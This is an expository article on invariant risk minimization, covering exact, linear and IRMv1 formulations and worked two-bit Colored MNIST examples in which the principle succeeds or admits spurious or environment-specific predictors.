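# Why exact invariant risk minimization can fail to capture invariance

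## Invariant risk minimization and its exact objective

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a machine learning principle for training predictors that keep working when the data change. It uses training data from several sources, such as different countries or years, to search for features of the input for which the same prediction rule is optimal in every source. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a remedy for models that learn accidental regularities of their training set. The hope is that a rule that is optimal in every training source reflects something stable about the problem, and so will also work on data from new sources.

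A network trained on that idea can fail because of too little data, a poor optimizer, or a badly chosen setting. A more basic question is whether the idea itself is right, meaning whether the exact solution, given unlimited data, has a stable relation to the label.

### Telling the cow from the pasture

The standard illustration is a classifier trained on photographs of cows and camels, in which most of the cows stand on green pasture and most of the camels in desert. The classifier can get nearly all of these pictures right by separating green backgrounds from beige ones, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. The example is based on failures shown in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), where recognition systems labeled cows correctly on alpine pastures but missed or mislabeled them on beaches. The paper also introduced a dataset to measure the effect, on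 which recognition generalized poorly to new locations.

When photographs from different places are pooled, green backgrounds and body shape both correlate with the label "cow", and green may well be easier to learn. The data can show that the background is incidental only if the photographs stay sorted by origin. In the example of Arjovsky and colleagues, 80% of the cows from one country stand on green pasture, as do 90% of those from another. The link between green and "cow" is strong in both countries, but its strength varies, whereas the features that make a cow recognizable as a cow should be the same in both. People usually shuffle all their data together before training, which removes this evidence.

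The idea of using such variation came from causal inference. In a causal model, the distribution of a variable, given all of its direct causes, stays the same when someone intervenes on anything else in the system. Economists had discussed this property as "autonomy" since the 1940s, and *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned it into a search procedure called invariant causal prediction. For each subset of the measured variables, the procedure tests whether the label's relation to that subset is the same in all experimental settings. It keeps only the variables that occur in every subset that passes. With high probability, every variable it keeps is a direct cause. If the settings barely differ, many subsets pass and the procedure may keep nothing, which is the right result when the data cannot identify the causes.

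This does not work for photographs, because nobody has a causal graph of pixels and the search over subsets grows exponentially with the number of variables. A small example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows a further limit. Let X1 be Gaussian with variance σ², let Y be X1 plus noise that also has variance σ², and let X2 be Y plus noise of variance 1. X1 is a cause of Y, X2 is an effect, and σ² differs from source to source. A regression of Y on X1 alone has the coefficient 1 whatever σ² is. A regression on both has the weights 1/(σ² + 1) and σ²/(σ² + 1), or 0.09 and 0.91 when σ² is 10, and 0.05 and 0.95 when it is 20. Only the first regression is the same in every source. But the spread of its errors changes with σ², so a test that compares the whole distribution of the errors would reject it too. The average of Y given X1 does not change, and IRM is designed to find this weaker kind of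 stability.

In the same example, the rule that ignores both inputs and always predicts zero is also perfectly stable. Stability alone is easy to achieve, so any usable principle has to combine it with accuracy.

### Exact IRM

An environment e is one source of data, treated as a probability distribution over inputs X and labels Y. A representation φ is a function that turns the input into features, and a classifier w is a function that turns those features into a prediction (the literature says "classifier" even when the label is a number). Together they make a predictor f = w∘φ, which applies φ first and then w. In the cow problem, a good φ would keep the animal and drop the background.

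A loss function scores a prediction against the true label, and the risk Rₑ(f) is the expected loss of f in environment e. The expectation is over the environment's full distribution, not a sample, so any statement about risks assumes unlimited data.

The goal is to minimize the worst-case risk, the highest risk of f over all the environments it may meet, of which the training environments are only a few. In the Gaussian example, a new environment can set X2 to an arbitrarily large value, so every linear rule that puts weight on X2 has unbounded worst-case risk. The rule that predicts X1 is the only linear rule with finite worst-case risk. Nobody can minimize the worst-case risk directly, because most of the environments are unseen. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the usual substitute, minimizes the sum of the training risks, Σₑ Rₑ(f), without further constraints. Minimizing the largest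 training risk instead does not remove X2 in the Gaussian example. Arjovsky and colleagues showed that, under regularity conditions, this approach reduces to a weighted sum of the same training risks, and no choice of weights removes X2 from the resulting rule.

Exact IRM keeps the sum and adds a constraint:

minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w∘φ) over all φ and w,

subject to: in every training environment e, Rₑ(w∘φ) ≤ Rₑ(v∘φ) for every function v.

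This is a two-level problem because each constraint contains its own minimization. The constraints hold if, with the representation fixed, no classifier v has lower risk than w in any environment. We call this condition simultaneous optimality, and we call a predictor feasible if it meets the condition. Exact IRM selects the feasible predictor with the lowest summed training risk, so it rejects stable but useless rules such as "always zero" when something better is feasible.

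The classifier w has to be optimal only among functions of φ(X). A classifier with access to the discarded background could well do better in every training environment, and the constraint permits this because φ is meant to discard information. The problem also has no penalty or tuning weight, so it excludes any predictor that violates the constraint even slightly.

With square or logistic loss, the condition means that the expected label at each value of φ(X) is the same in all the training environments where that value occurs. Simultaneous optimality is supposed to capture invariance in this sense.

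### Linear exact IRM

Searching over every function v is infeasible in general, so a practical version needs a smaller class of classifiers. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) includes this class explicitly in the condition, so w has to be optimal only among the classifiers in it. In linear exact IRM, w and every alternative v are linear functions of the features, but the representation can be nonlinear, such as a deep network. The constraint is still exact, with no penalty.

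It has shrunk further than one might expect. Suppose f = w∘φ is feasible with a linear w. Every multiple c·w is linear too, so no multiple c·f has a lower risk than f in any training environment. Now turn this around. If no multiple c·f ever beats f, then f itself can serve as a one-dimensional representation with the number 1 as its classifier, and it is feasible. So however many features φ produces, the linear condition comes down to a single scalar multiplier: in no training environment can anyone improve f by stretching or shrinking all of its predictions by a common factor. For a convex and differentiable loss this is a statement about a slope,

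d/dc Rₑ(c·f) = 0 at c = 1, for every training environment e,

and for the square loss it becomes E[f(X)·(f(X) − Y)] = 0, with the expectation taken in e. That is one equation per environment, however complicated f may be.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) gives the proof that, under square or logistic loss, every predictor feasible for exact IRM is also feasible for linear exact IRM. The converse does not follow, because exact IRM allows predictions to be adjusted separately at each value of the features, while the linear version only allows all of them to be multiplied by a single number.

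Arjovsky and colleagues recognized this problem and gave the example of a representation that maps every input to zero. All linear classifiers then output zero and perform equally well, so the zero predictor satisfies the invariance condition, even if the average label is far from zero and a constant prediction would do better. They expected the other half of the objective, low training risk, to rule out such cases. They left open whether some non-invariant predictor might satisfy both halves, and Kamath and colleagues found one that does.

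### IRMv1

The method that people actually run is IRMv1. It drops w as a separate object, lets φ output the prediction itself, and replaces the slope condition by a squared penalty:

minimize Σₑ [ Rₑ(φ) + λ · (d/dc Rₑ(c·φ) at c = 1)² ] over φ.

The weight λ controls the tradeoff between accuracy and satisfying the condition. At λ = 0 the objective is ERM, and as λ goes to infinity the population solution approaches that of linear exact IRM.

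Penalizing the squared slope avoids a problem with an alternative that may seem more natural, which is to fit the best linear classifier in each environment and penalize its distance from w. Arjovsky and colleagues tried this on the Gaussian example and found that the penalty jumps at the solution they wanted. As φ shrinks X2 towards zero, the best classifier compensates with an ever larger coefficient, so the distance grows as φ approaches the solution, where it should vanish. The squared slope is smooth there, needs no matrix inversion, and can be computed with an ordinary deep learning library.

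At any finite λ, a predictor may violate the condition if doing so lowers the training risk enough. The objective is also non-convex, so gradient descent can end in a poor local solution. In practice, the risks are estimated from samples.

Kamath and colleagues note that earlier work often used "IRM" for all three problems. That makes failures hard to interpret. If an IRMv1 run fails, the cause may be λ, the optimizer, the sample, the restriction to linear classifiers, or the principle. A counterexample to linear exact IRM rules out the first three causes, but only a counterexample to exact IRM shows a flaw in the principle. In *Against All Likelihood* (2026), Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's inventors, still presents the exact form as the formal version of a general principle of invariance, though he concedes that the empirical evidence for IRM over ERM was limited.

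### A case where it works

The best-known test problem is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from a standard collection of handwritten digits. They give digits 0–4 one label and digits 5–9 the other, then flip a random 25% of the labels. They also color each image red or green so that the color matches the label, except in 20% of cases in one training environment and 10% in the other. Color therefore predicts the label better than the digit's shape does in training (80–90% accuracy versus 75%), but in the test environment it mismatches the label 90% of the time.

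A network trained by ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test, well below the 50% expected from guessing. IRMv1 reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test. A network that saw only grayscale images got 73.0% in the test, and the best possible accuracy for a rule that ignores color is 75%. Kamath and colleagues point out that IRMv1's hyperparameters were selected using accuracy in the test environment, so its test result is better evidence of what IRMv1 can reach than of what a user without test labels should expect.

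To study the exact problems, Kamath and colleagues replaced each image with two bits. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The bit X1 represents the digit and equals Y, except that it has the wrong sign with probability α. The bit X2 represents the color and has the wrong sign with probability β, independently of X1. Each pair (α, β) defines an environment. Within a family of environments, α stays fixed and β varies, so X1 is the stable bit and X2 is the spurious one.

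The Colored MNIST numbers correspond to α = 0.25, with β = 0.1 and 0.2 in training and β = 0.9 in testing. The loss is half the squared error, ½(f(X) − Y)².

ERM weights the two training environments equally, so its solution is the expected label given both bits at the average β, 0.15. When both bits are +1, this is

(0.75 · 0.85 − 0.25 · 0.15) / (0.75 · 0.85 + 0.25 · 0.15) ≈ 0.889.

When X1 is +1 and X2 is −1, the same calculation gives about −0.308. Negating both X1 and X2 negates the prediction, which gives the values for the other two inputs. The prediction always has the same sign as X2, so at β = 0.9 its sign is wrong 90% of the time.

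Solving exact IRM starts with finding the feasible predictors. If φ keeps only X2, the expected label at X2 = +1 is 1 − 2β, which is 0.8 in one training environment and 0.6 in the other, so no single classifier is optimal in both. If φ keeps both bits, the expected label at (+1, +1) is about 0.93 in one environment and 0.85 in the other, so again no single classifier is optimal in both. If φ keeps only X1, the expected label is 0.5·X1, which does not depend on β. There are only four possible inputs, so Kamath and colleagues could check every way of grouping them. Three groupings allow a classifier that is optimal in both environments: by X1, by the product X1·X2, and all four inputs together. The last two give the same predictor, zero everywhere. The only feasible predictors are therefore 0.5·X1 and zero, and 0.5·X1 has the lower training risk.

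| Predictor | Risk at β = 0.1 (training) | Risk at β = 0.2 (training) | Risk at β = 0.9 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.167 | 0.269 | 0.985 |
| Exact IRM, 0.5·X1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

ERM has much lower risk than the other predictors in both training environments, but its test risk is almost twice that of a predictor that ignores the inputs. Exact IRM has higher training risk than ERM, but its risk is the same in every environment. Linear exact IRM also selects 0.5·X1 here, although with α = 0.1 and similar training environments it does not select the stable rule.

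### The inference and its premises

Success on one example with four inputs does not show that the method works in general. Arjovsky and colleagues made the general argument in two steps. First, a predictor that has low training risk and is invariant across all environments will have low risk in all of them. Second, if the training environments are diverse enough, a predictor that is invariant across them is invariant across all environments. They proved the second step for linear models, given enough environments and certain conditions on how the data are generated. The theorem does not cover the two-bit family because it assumes independent additive noise, and a sign flip is not additive noise of that kind.

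Written out in full, the route from "one classifier is optimal in every training environment" to "this predictor will transfer" needs six premises.

1. An optimal classifier exists. Under logistic loss, if the features determine the label with certainty, the risk keeps falling as the predictions grow, and no classifier attains the minimum.
2. The optimal classifier fixes the conditional distribution of the label given the representation. For a label of ±1, the expected label settles the whole distribution. For a label that can take any numerical value, the square loss settles only the mean.
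3. The allowed class contains that classifier. Exact IRM allows every function, so the premise has bite only for restricted versions such as linear exact IRM.
4. The environments overlap, in that the same values of the representation occur in more than one of them. If a value occurs in a single environment, there is nothing to compare it with.
5. Stability across the training environments extends to new ones. In the two-bit family any two different values of β are enough for this. An arbitrary new environment need not resemble the old ones at all.
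6. The feasible predictor that is best in training is also the best elsewhere. With α = 0.25 the only competitor of 0.5·X1 is the zero predictor, which loses everywhere. Where two informative predictors are both feasible, and the risk of one of them changes between environments, their order in training may not be their order in the test.

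## When one shared optimal classifier implies a stable conditional mean

Simultaneous optimality requires one classifier to minimize the risk, which is an average over a whole environment, in every environment. People want an invariant predictor to use features that have the same expected label in every environment. With an unrestricted classifier and square or logistic loss, these two conditions are equivalent for feature values that occur in more than one environment. Feature values that occur in only one environment are unconstrained, so if the environments have no feature values in common, the condition holds trivially.

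### The equivalence and its proof

Arjovsky and colleagues stated the equivalence briefly when they introduced IRM, and Kamath and colleagues wrote out a proof. Take square loss with a numerical label, or logistic loss with a label of ±1, and write mₑ(z) for the expected label E[Y | φ(X) = z] in environment e. Then some classifier w is optimal on φ in every environment at once if and only if

mₑ(z) = mₑ′(z) for all environments e and e′ and every value z that φ(X) takes in both.

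The proof depends on w being unrestricted. The risk of w∘φ is the average, over the values z, of the expected loss at z. An unrestricted w can take any value at one z regardless of its values elsewhere, so minimizing the risk means finding, separately for each z, the number ω with the lowest expected loss there.

For the square loss, that expected loss is

E[½(ω − Y)² | φ(X) = z] = ½(ω − mₑ(z))² + ½ Varₑ(Y | φ(X) = z).

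The variance term does not involve ω, so the unique minimizer is ω = mₑ(z).

For the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−ωY)), let p be the probability that Y = +1 at z. The expected loss is p·log(1 + e^(−ω)) + (1 − p)·log(1 + e^ω), and its derivative is 1/(1 + e^(−ω)) − p. This is zero at

ω = log(p / (1 − p)) = log((1 + mₑ(z)) / (1 − mₑ(z))),

because mₑ(z) = 2p − 1. An expected label of 0.5, for example, gives log 3, or about 1.10. (An expected label of exactly +1 or −1 has no finite minimizer and needs separate treatment.)

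Under both losses, the best prediction at z and the expected label at z determine each other. Suppose one w is optimal in both e and e′, and z occurs in both. Then w(z) is the unique best prediction at z in both environments, so the expected labels at z agree. Conversely, suppose the expected labels agree wherever environments share a z. Define w(z) as the best prediction at z in any environment where z occurs. The choice of environment doesn't matter, so w is well defined and optimal in all of them. With continuous features, these statements about z should allow for exceptions of probability zero.

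By the square-loss formula, if w(z) differs from mₑ(z), the excess risk in e is half the squared gap, weighted by how often z occurs in e. A gap at a value that occurs once in a million examples is therefore enough to disqualify the predictor.

For cross-entropy, which extends logistic loss to any number of classes, Lopez-Paz reduces the constraint to Y ⊥ E | φ(X), where E is the index of the training environment. This means that once the features φ(X) are known, knowing which environment an example came from provides no further information about its label.

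### The two-bit family

The equivalence reduces the two-bit family to a counting problem. An unrestricted w can undo any relabeling of the values of φ, so the only thing that matters about a representation is which of the four inputs it merges. Four inputs can be grouped in 15 ways. A grouping satisfies the invariance constraint if the expected label within each group is the same in all training environments.

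Kamath and colleagues computed the expected label for all 15 non-empty sets of inputs. Flipping the sign of both bits only flips the sign of the expected label, so only nine cases need to be considered. The numerical columns use α = 0.25, as in Colored MNIST.

| Set of inputs (X1, X2) | Expected label | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | (1 − α − β) / (1 − α − β + 2αβ) | 0.929 | 0.846 |
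| (+1, −1) | (β − α) / (α + β − 2αβ) | −0.500 | −0.143 |
| X1 = +1 | 1 − 2α | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| X2 = +1 | 1 − 2β | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| X1 = X2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 ≠ X2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| all but (−1, −1) | (1 − α − β) / (1 + α + β − 2αβ) | 0.500 | 0.407 |
| all but (−1, +1) | (β − α) / (2 − α − β + 2αβ) | −0.088 | −0.030 |
| all four | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At (+1, +1), the odds of Y = +1 against Y = −1 are (1 − α)/α times (1 − β)/β, which fall strictly as β rises. At (+1, −1), the second factor is inverted, so the odds rise strictly with β. Two different values of β therefore never give the same expected label at any single input. This rules out the 11 of the 15 groupings that leave some input on its own.

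The four remaining groupings are all inputs together and the three ways of splitting them into two pairs. Pairing by X2 fails because 1 − 2β changes with β. The other three groupings correspond to the constant representation, X1 and X1·X2, and they yield only two predictors, zero and (1 − 2α)·X1. Under logistic loss, the second predictor becomes log((1 − α)/α)·X1, which makes the same decisions because it has the same sign as (1 − 2α)·X1 on every input.

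The same argument holds for values other than 0.1 and 0.2, because any two distinct values of β eliminate the same 12 groupings, and the expected labels in the other three do not depend on β. So for any α strictly between 0 and 1, a predictor that is feasible in two environments of the family is feasible in all of them, including those where the correlation between color and label is reversed. Adding more training environments therefore rules out no further predictors. With infinite data, even β = 0.2 and β = 0.2001 would be enough. If the two values are equal, all 15 groupings pass, so the exact IRM constraint has no effect.

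The product X1·X2 depends on the spurious bit but still satisfies the invariance condition. Its value depends only on whether the two bits agree. Reversing the label reverses both bits and leaves their product unchanged, so the product carries no information about the sign of Y, and the expected label given the product is zero in every environment. The bits agree 70% of the time at β = 0.1, 65% at β = 0.2 and 30% at β = 0.9, but the condition does not restrict how often each feature value occurs.

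An invariant representation can therefore contain spurious information, although in this family the result rules out any feasible predictor that uses it. Combining two invariant representations can also produce one that is not invariant. X1 and X1·X2 are each invariant, but together they determine both bits, and the representation that keeps both bits is not invariant. The product indicates how reliable X1 is (at β = 0.1, X1 is right 27 times out of 28 when the bits agree), and that reliability changes between environments.

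### Calibration in every environment

For the square loss there is another way to state feasibility, and it removes the representation from the condition. A predictor f is feasible for exact IRM if and only if, in every training environment,

E[Y | f(X)] = f(X).

Statisticians call this property calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of rain.

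If f is calibrated in every environment, let the representation φ be f and let w be the identity. At each value t of the representation, the expected label is t in every environment where t occurs, and w(t) = t, so w is optimal in every environment. Conversely, suppose f = w∘φ is feasible. By the pointwise argument above, E[Y | φ(X)] = w(φ(X)) = f(X) in each environment. Averaging over all the values of φ(X) that lead to the same prediction gives E[Y | f(X)] = f(X), so f is calibrated in each environment.

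Logistic loss gives the same result once the output f is converted to a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−f)), except for probabilities of 0 and 1.

The ERM solution to the two-bit problem shows how calibration on pooled data can mislead. Its prediction of 0.889 at (+1, +1) is calibrated on the equal mixture of the two training environments, but not on either one alone. The prediction is off by only about 0.04 in each training environment, but at β = 0.9 the average label at the same input is −0.5.

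A calibrated predictor need not be accurate. A constant prediction is calibrated if it equals the average label, so the zero predictor is calibrated throughout the two-bit family, where both labels are always equally common. If 60% of the animals in one country's photographs are cows and 40% in another's, no constant is calibrated in both countries. Exact IRM can then have no feasible predictor, for instance if the inputs are pure noise, whereas the zero predictor is always feasible for linear exact IRM.

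Checking calibration requires only predictions and labels, not knowledge of what the network's features mean. Arjovsky and colleagues made a similar check for Colored MNIST by plotting the probability of a label given the network's output, with a separate curve for each environment. The curves of the IRMv1 network were closer together than those of the ERM network, but still differed at extreme outputs. They suspected that there was too little data at those outputs to estimate the small differences. Curves that coincide show that the output is an invariant *representation*. The predictor is calibrated only if the curves also match the predicted probabilities, and if they coincide but don't match, applying the same correction in every environment can fix this.

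In experiments on Colored MNIST and four WILDS datasets, training a model, or adjusting an existing one, to be calibrated in several domains at once significantly improved its performance on unseen domains. This supports calibration across domains as a useful training goal, but it is weaker evidence about the exact condition, which a trained network meets only approximately.

### From a stable mean to low worst-case risk

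A stable expected label is not enough to make a predictor the best choice in new environments. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives additional conditions that are sufficient. It assumes a representation φ* for which the expected label given φ*(X) is the same in all environments, seen and unseen, and the variance of the label around that expectation is a single constant, ξ². It also assumes that in at least one environment φ*(X) contains all the information X contains about Y. Under these assumptions, the predictor that outputs the expected label given φ*(X) minimizes the worst-case risk under square loss.

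Without the factor of one half, this predictor's risk is ξ² in every environment, so its worst-case risk is also ξ². In the special environment, no predictor can have a risk below ξ², because the rest of X does not help prediction there. Every other predictor therefore has a worst-case risk of at least ξ².

The two-bit family meets both assumptions. The special environment is β = 0.5, in which the color bit is a coin toss. With α = 0.25, the variance of the label given X1 is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, and the predictor 0.5·X1 has a risk of half that, 0.375, at every β. No predictor has a lower worst-case risk over the family. This is about the best outcome one could hope for from exact IRM, because two training environments are enough to identify the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk over all of them.

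The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions, which training data cannot confirm because they concern unseen environments. Constant variance is also a real restriction for numerical labels, and it excludes the Gaussian example, where the noise in Y changes.

### Features that only one environment produces

The equivalence compares expected labels only at values of φ(X) that two environments share. If a representation gives them no values in common, it satisfies the condition trivially, regardless of how it relates to the label.

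If the environments have no inputs in common, the identity representation, φ(X) = X, satisfies the IRM constraint. It discards nothing, so with an unrestricted classifier no other representation can have lower training risk. Exact IRM then predicts each environment's own E[Y | X] on that environment's inputs. ERM has the same solution without the constraint, because pooling the data does not mix outcomes from different environments at any input.

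A small change to the two-bit problem causes this. Keep α = 0.25 and the training values β = 0.1 and β = 0.2, and add a third input, a stamp that is A on every example from the first environment and B on every example from the second. Within each environment, the stamp is independent of the label. But no full input now occurs in both environments, so a predictor can use the stamp to apply the best rule for each environment and still be feasible. Its training risks are 0.161 and 0.264, against 0.375 for 0.5·X1, so exact IRM selects it. At β = 0.9, its risk is 1.18 if the test examples have stamp A and 0.83 if they have stamp B, both worse than the risk of 0.5 from predicting zero. For a stamp that never occurred in training, the predictor is undefined.

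The predictor 0.5·X1 is still feasible here, but the constraint no longer excludes its competitors. The problem depends on the representation as well as the data, because the environments overlap completely if the representation drops the stamp and not at all if it keeps it. Exact IRM minimizes training risk over all feasible representations, so the objective favors keeping the environments apart whenever that lowers the risk.

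Exact IRM and ERM also coincide in a benign case, covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes between environments but the expected label for a given input does not. The identity representation passes because of this stability. Ahuja and colleagues showed that both methods then approach E[Y | X] as the data grow and need similar numbers of examples, so neither is clearly preferable. The identity also passes in the stamped case, so telling the two apart requires knowing whether the environments overlap.

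A little overlap between the environments makes the lookup rule fail the exact condition, but only narrowly. If one stamp in a hundred is wrong, every full input occurs in both environments, and the expected labels disagree. The rule's excess risk over the best prediction from all three inputs is only about 0.0002 in each training environment, because the excess comes only from the rare examples with the wrong stamp. The rule would therefore satisfy any version of the condition with a tolerance larger than that.

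*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) builds a counterexample to IRMv1 in a similar situation. It assumes that the environments are Gaussian, with centers drawn at random. Gaussian distributions overlap everywhere, but in high dimensions the centers lie far apart, and nearly all of the probability lies in separate regions. The paper constructs a predictor that equals the best invariant predictor on all but an exponentially small fraction of the training data and equals the ERM solution everywhere else. Its IRMv1 objective is close to optimal, but on a test environment a moderate distance from the training ones, it behaves like ERM on almost every input. This predictor's failure shows up only at test time, whereas the stamp rule already uses the spurious bit in training. Both failures occur because the objective hardly constrains predictions where the environments do not overlap.

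Kamath and colleagues credit Ahuja and colleagues with the argument that IRM can have an advantage over ERM only if the environments overlap significantly.

Arjovsky and colleagues consider two remedies for this difficulty in the dialogue that closes their paper. One is to transform the inputs into features that cover the same range in every environment. The other, which they adopted, is to assume that the classifier has a simple form, such as a linear function, so that a rule learned on one range of inputs also makes definite predictions on another. For example, suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 1 in one environment, where the expected label is X, and between 2 and 3 in the other, where it is 2X. An unrestricted classifier on φ(X) = X can follow both rules, but a linear one cannot, because the best slope is 1 in the first environment and 2 in the second. The linear restriction therefore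 makes the mismatch detectable even though the input ranges do not overlap.

Restricting the classifier to linear functions works only if φ is restricted too. A flexible φ can output X on the first range and 2X on the second, and the classifier that multiplies by 1 is then optimal in both environments. When φ is unrestricted, the same construction makes every predictor that is feasible for exact IRM feasible for linear exact IRM as well, so restricting the classifier alone cannot remove a predictor that was feasible only for lack of overlap. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this problem in their theorem by requiring the representation to be linear too, but deep networks are not linear.

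## Linear classifiers: a non-invariant predictor that passes the exact test

Restricting the classifier to linear functions causes another failure, unrelated to overlap. Kamath and colleagues found two-bit environments in which linear exact IRM selects a predictor that uses the spurious bit and does worse than plain ERM in a distant environment. All four inputs occur in every environment, the data are unlimited and the IRM condition holds exactly, so the failure comes from the linear restriction alone.

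### More features do not make the linear condition stricter

Kamath and colleagues prove that every predictor feasible for exact IRM also passes the scalar condition. The same lemma shows that, for any d, a linear classifier on d features admits exactly the same predictors as a single scalar multiplier. In both cases, any multiple of an allowed classifier is also allowed, so no multiple of a feasible predictor can have lower risk than the predictor itself.

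Any predictor f that passes the scalar condition gives a representation with d features. Let u be any vector of length 1 in d dimensions, and let φ(x) = f(x)·u, so that each feature is a multiple of f(x). The linear classifier with weights u returns f. Any other linear classifier, with weights v, returns (v·u)·f(x), which is a multiple of f and so, by the scalar condition, cannot beat it.

A linear classifier on 500 features would impose a stricter condition if the features were fixed in advance, but IRM learns the features, and all 500 can always be copies of the same number.

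Arjovsky and colleagues had proved a version of this for linear representations. A linear predictor with weight vector v is feasible if and only if v·∇Rₑ(v) = 0 in every environment, meaning that the risk gradient is perpendicular to v. The representations that work are those that discard every direction in which some environment's gradient points. A predictor can therefore pass with a representation that keeps one direction and fail with any that keeps more. Arjovsky and colleagues held that a predictor generalizes because representations with many directions exist, but the condition does not require such a representation.

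### One equation per environment

For the square loss, the scalar condition in environment e is

E[(f(X) − Y)·f(X)] = 0, or equivalently E[f(X)·Y] = E[f(X)²].

If we plot the label against the prediction and fit a least-squares line through the origin, its slope is E[f(X)·Y] / E[f(X)²]. The linear condition requires this slope to be 1 in every environment. Exact IRM requires calibration, so the average label must equal the prediction at every predicted value. The linear condition allows the average label to be above the prediction at some values and below it at others, as long as the fitted slope is 1.

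In the two-bit family, Kamath and colleagues look at odd predictors, which change sign when both bits do. The ERM solution, 0.5·X1 and the zero predictor are all odd. An odd predictor has only two free values on the four inputs, so we can write it as f = w1·X1 + w2·X2. Let a = 1 − 2α and b = 1 − 2β, which are the correlations of the two bits with the label. Then E[X1·Y] = a, E[X2·Y] = b and E[X1·X2] = ab, and the condition becomes

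w1² + w2² + 2ab·w1·w2 = a·w1 + b·w2.

Two training environments share a and differ in b. Subtracting one equation from the other and dividing by the difference in b leaves

2a·w1·w2 = w2.

If w2 = 0, the first equation gives w1 = 0 or w1 = a. These are the zero predictor and the stable predictor a·X1, the only two that are feasible for exact IRM. If w2 is not zero, we can divide by it, which gives w1 = 1/(2a). Putting this into the first equation cancels the terms with b and leaves w2² = 1/2 − 1/(4a²). So there are two more solutions:

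w1 = 1/(2a), w2 = ±√(1/2 − 1/(4a²)).

They exist when a² is greater than 1/2, so α must be below about 0.1464 or above about 0.8536. At a² = 1/2, both merge into a·X1. Kamath and colleagues first found them numerically, and Léon Bottou, one of IRM's inventors, then sent the group this closed form. *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label* (2024) starts from the same pair of equations to compare IRMv1 with other penalties when the environments also contain noise.

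Neither extra solution depends on β. In the plane of the two weights, each environment's equation describes an ellipse, and every ellipse in the family passes through the same four points. Arjovsky and colleagues drew such surfaces in their original paper to show that the solutions fall into separate pieces and that training can end in the wrong one, such as the piece around zero. In the two-bit family, perfect optimization picks one of the wrong points whenever that point has the lowest training risk.

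### What linear exact IRM selects at α = 0.1

In this example, α = 0.1, the training environments have β = 0.2 and β = 0.25, and the test environment has β = 0.9. The stable bit is right 90% of the time, and the spurious bit is right 80% of the time in the first training environment and 75% in the second. Unlike in Colored MNIST, the stable bit is more accurate in both training environments.

With a = 0.8, the extra solution with positive w2 is f₁ = 0.625·X1 + 0.331·X2. The columns for the two inputs give the prediction when X1 is +1.

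| Predictor | At (+1, +1) | At (+1, −1) | Risk at β = 0.2 | Risk at β = 0.25 | Risk at β = 0.9 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.150 | 0.161 | 0.304 |
| Exact IRM, 0.8·X1 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| Linear exact IRM, f₁ | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.151 | 0.167 | 0.382 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

(Kamath and colleagues list 0.28 for the test risk of ERM. That is the value for an average training β of 0.25, whereas 0.2 and 0.25 average 0.225, which gives 0.304. The ranking is the same either way.)

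Both f₁ and 0.8·X1 satisfy the linear condition, and f₁ has the lower training risk, so linear exact IRM selects it. The test risk of f₁ is more than twice that of 0.8·X1 and higher than ERM's. Linear exact IRM puts a weight of 0.331 on the spurious bit, compared with 0.246 for ERM.

As the penalty weight λ grows, the population solution of IRMv1 therefore moves smoothly from ERM at λ = 0 towards f₁, relying more and more on X2. Kamath and colleagues computed this solution by enumerating the stationary points, so that a poor optimizer could not distort the result. A user who responds to bad transfer by raising λ makes it worse.

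*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point with α = 0.1 and training environments β = 0.11 and β = 0.4. The penalty is zero for both f₁ and 0.8·X1, and f₁ has lower training risk, so no value of λ makes 0.8·X1 the minimizer. The risk of f₁ is 0.121 in the first environment and 0.217 in the second, while the risk of 0.8·X1 is 0.18 in both. Although f₁ is worse in the second environment, the objective sums the risks, and f₁'s advantage in the first is larger. The paper's remedy is to also penalize differences in risk between environments.

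f₁ and the ERM solution both have the same sign as X1 on every input. When only the sign is used to choose between two classes, all three nonzero predictors still get 90% accuracy in every environment, including the test. The odd false solutions never change a decision in this family, because w1 is larger than |w2| whenever X1 ever disagrees with the label and a is positive. But the size of the predictions is wrong. At β = 0.9, f₁ predicts 0.956 when both bits are +1, although the average label there is zero. This matters if someone reads the output as a degree of confidence. A similar false solution exists under logistic loss, and Kamath and colleagues also found traces of the failure in trained networks.

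### How the errors cancel

At β = 0.2, the expected label is 0.946 when both bits are +1, and 0.385 when X1 is +1 and X2 is −1. f₁ predicts 0.956 and 0.294, which is slightly too high in the first case and clearly too low in the second, so it is not calibrated.

The condition averages the product of each prediction and its error. The bits agree in 74% of examples, so the agreeing inputs contribute 0.74 × 0.956 × (0.956 − 0.946) ≈ +0.0069. The disagreeing inputs contribute 0.26 × 0.294 × (0.294 − 0.385) ≈ −0.0069. These results are computed from unrounded values. The calculation shows the inputs with X1 = 1; for those with X1 = −1, the prediction and error both change sign, so their product is the same. The two contributions cancel because the larger error occurs on inputs that are less common and have predictions closer to zero.

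| β | Expected label at (+1, +1) | Expected label at (+1, −1) | Contribution when the bits agree | Contribution when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.946 | 0.385 | +0.0069 | −0.0069 |
| 0.25 | 0.929 | 0.500 | +0.0182 | −0.0182 |
| 0.9 | 0.000 | 0.976 | +0.1644 | −0.1644 |

The cancellation is still exact at β = 0.9, where the errors are very large. So in every environment of the family, f₁ has the property that linear exact IRM tests for. This property extrapolates from training to test, but it is of little use.

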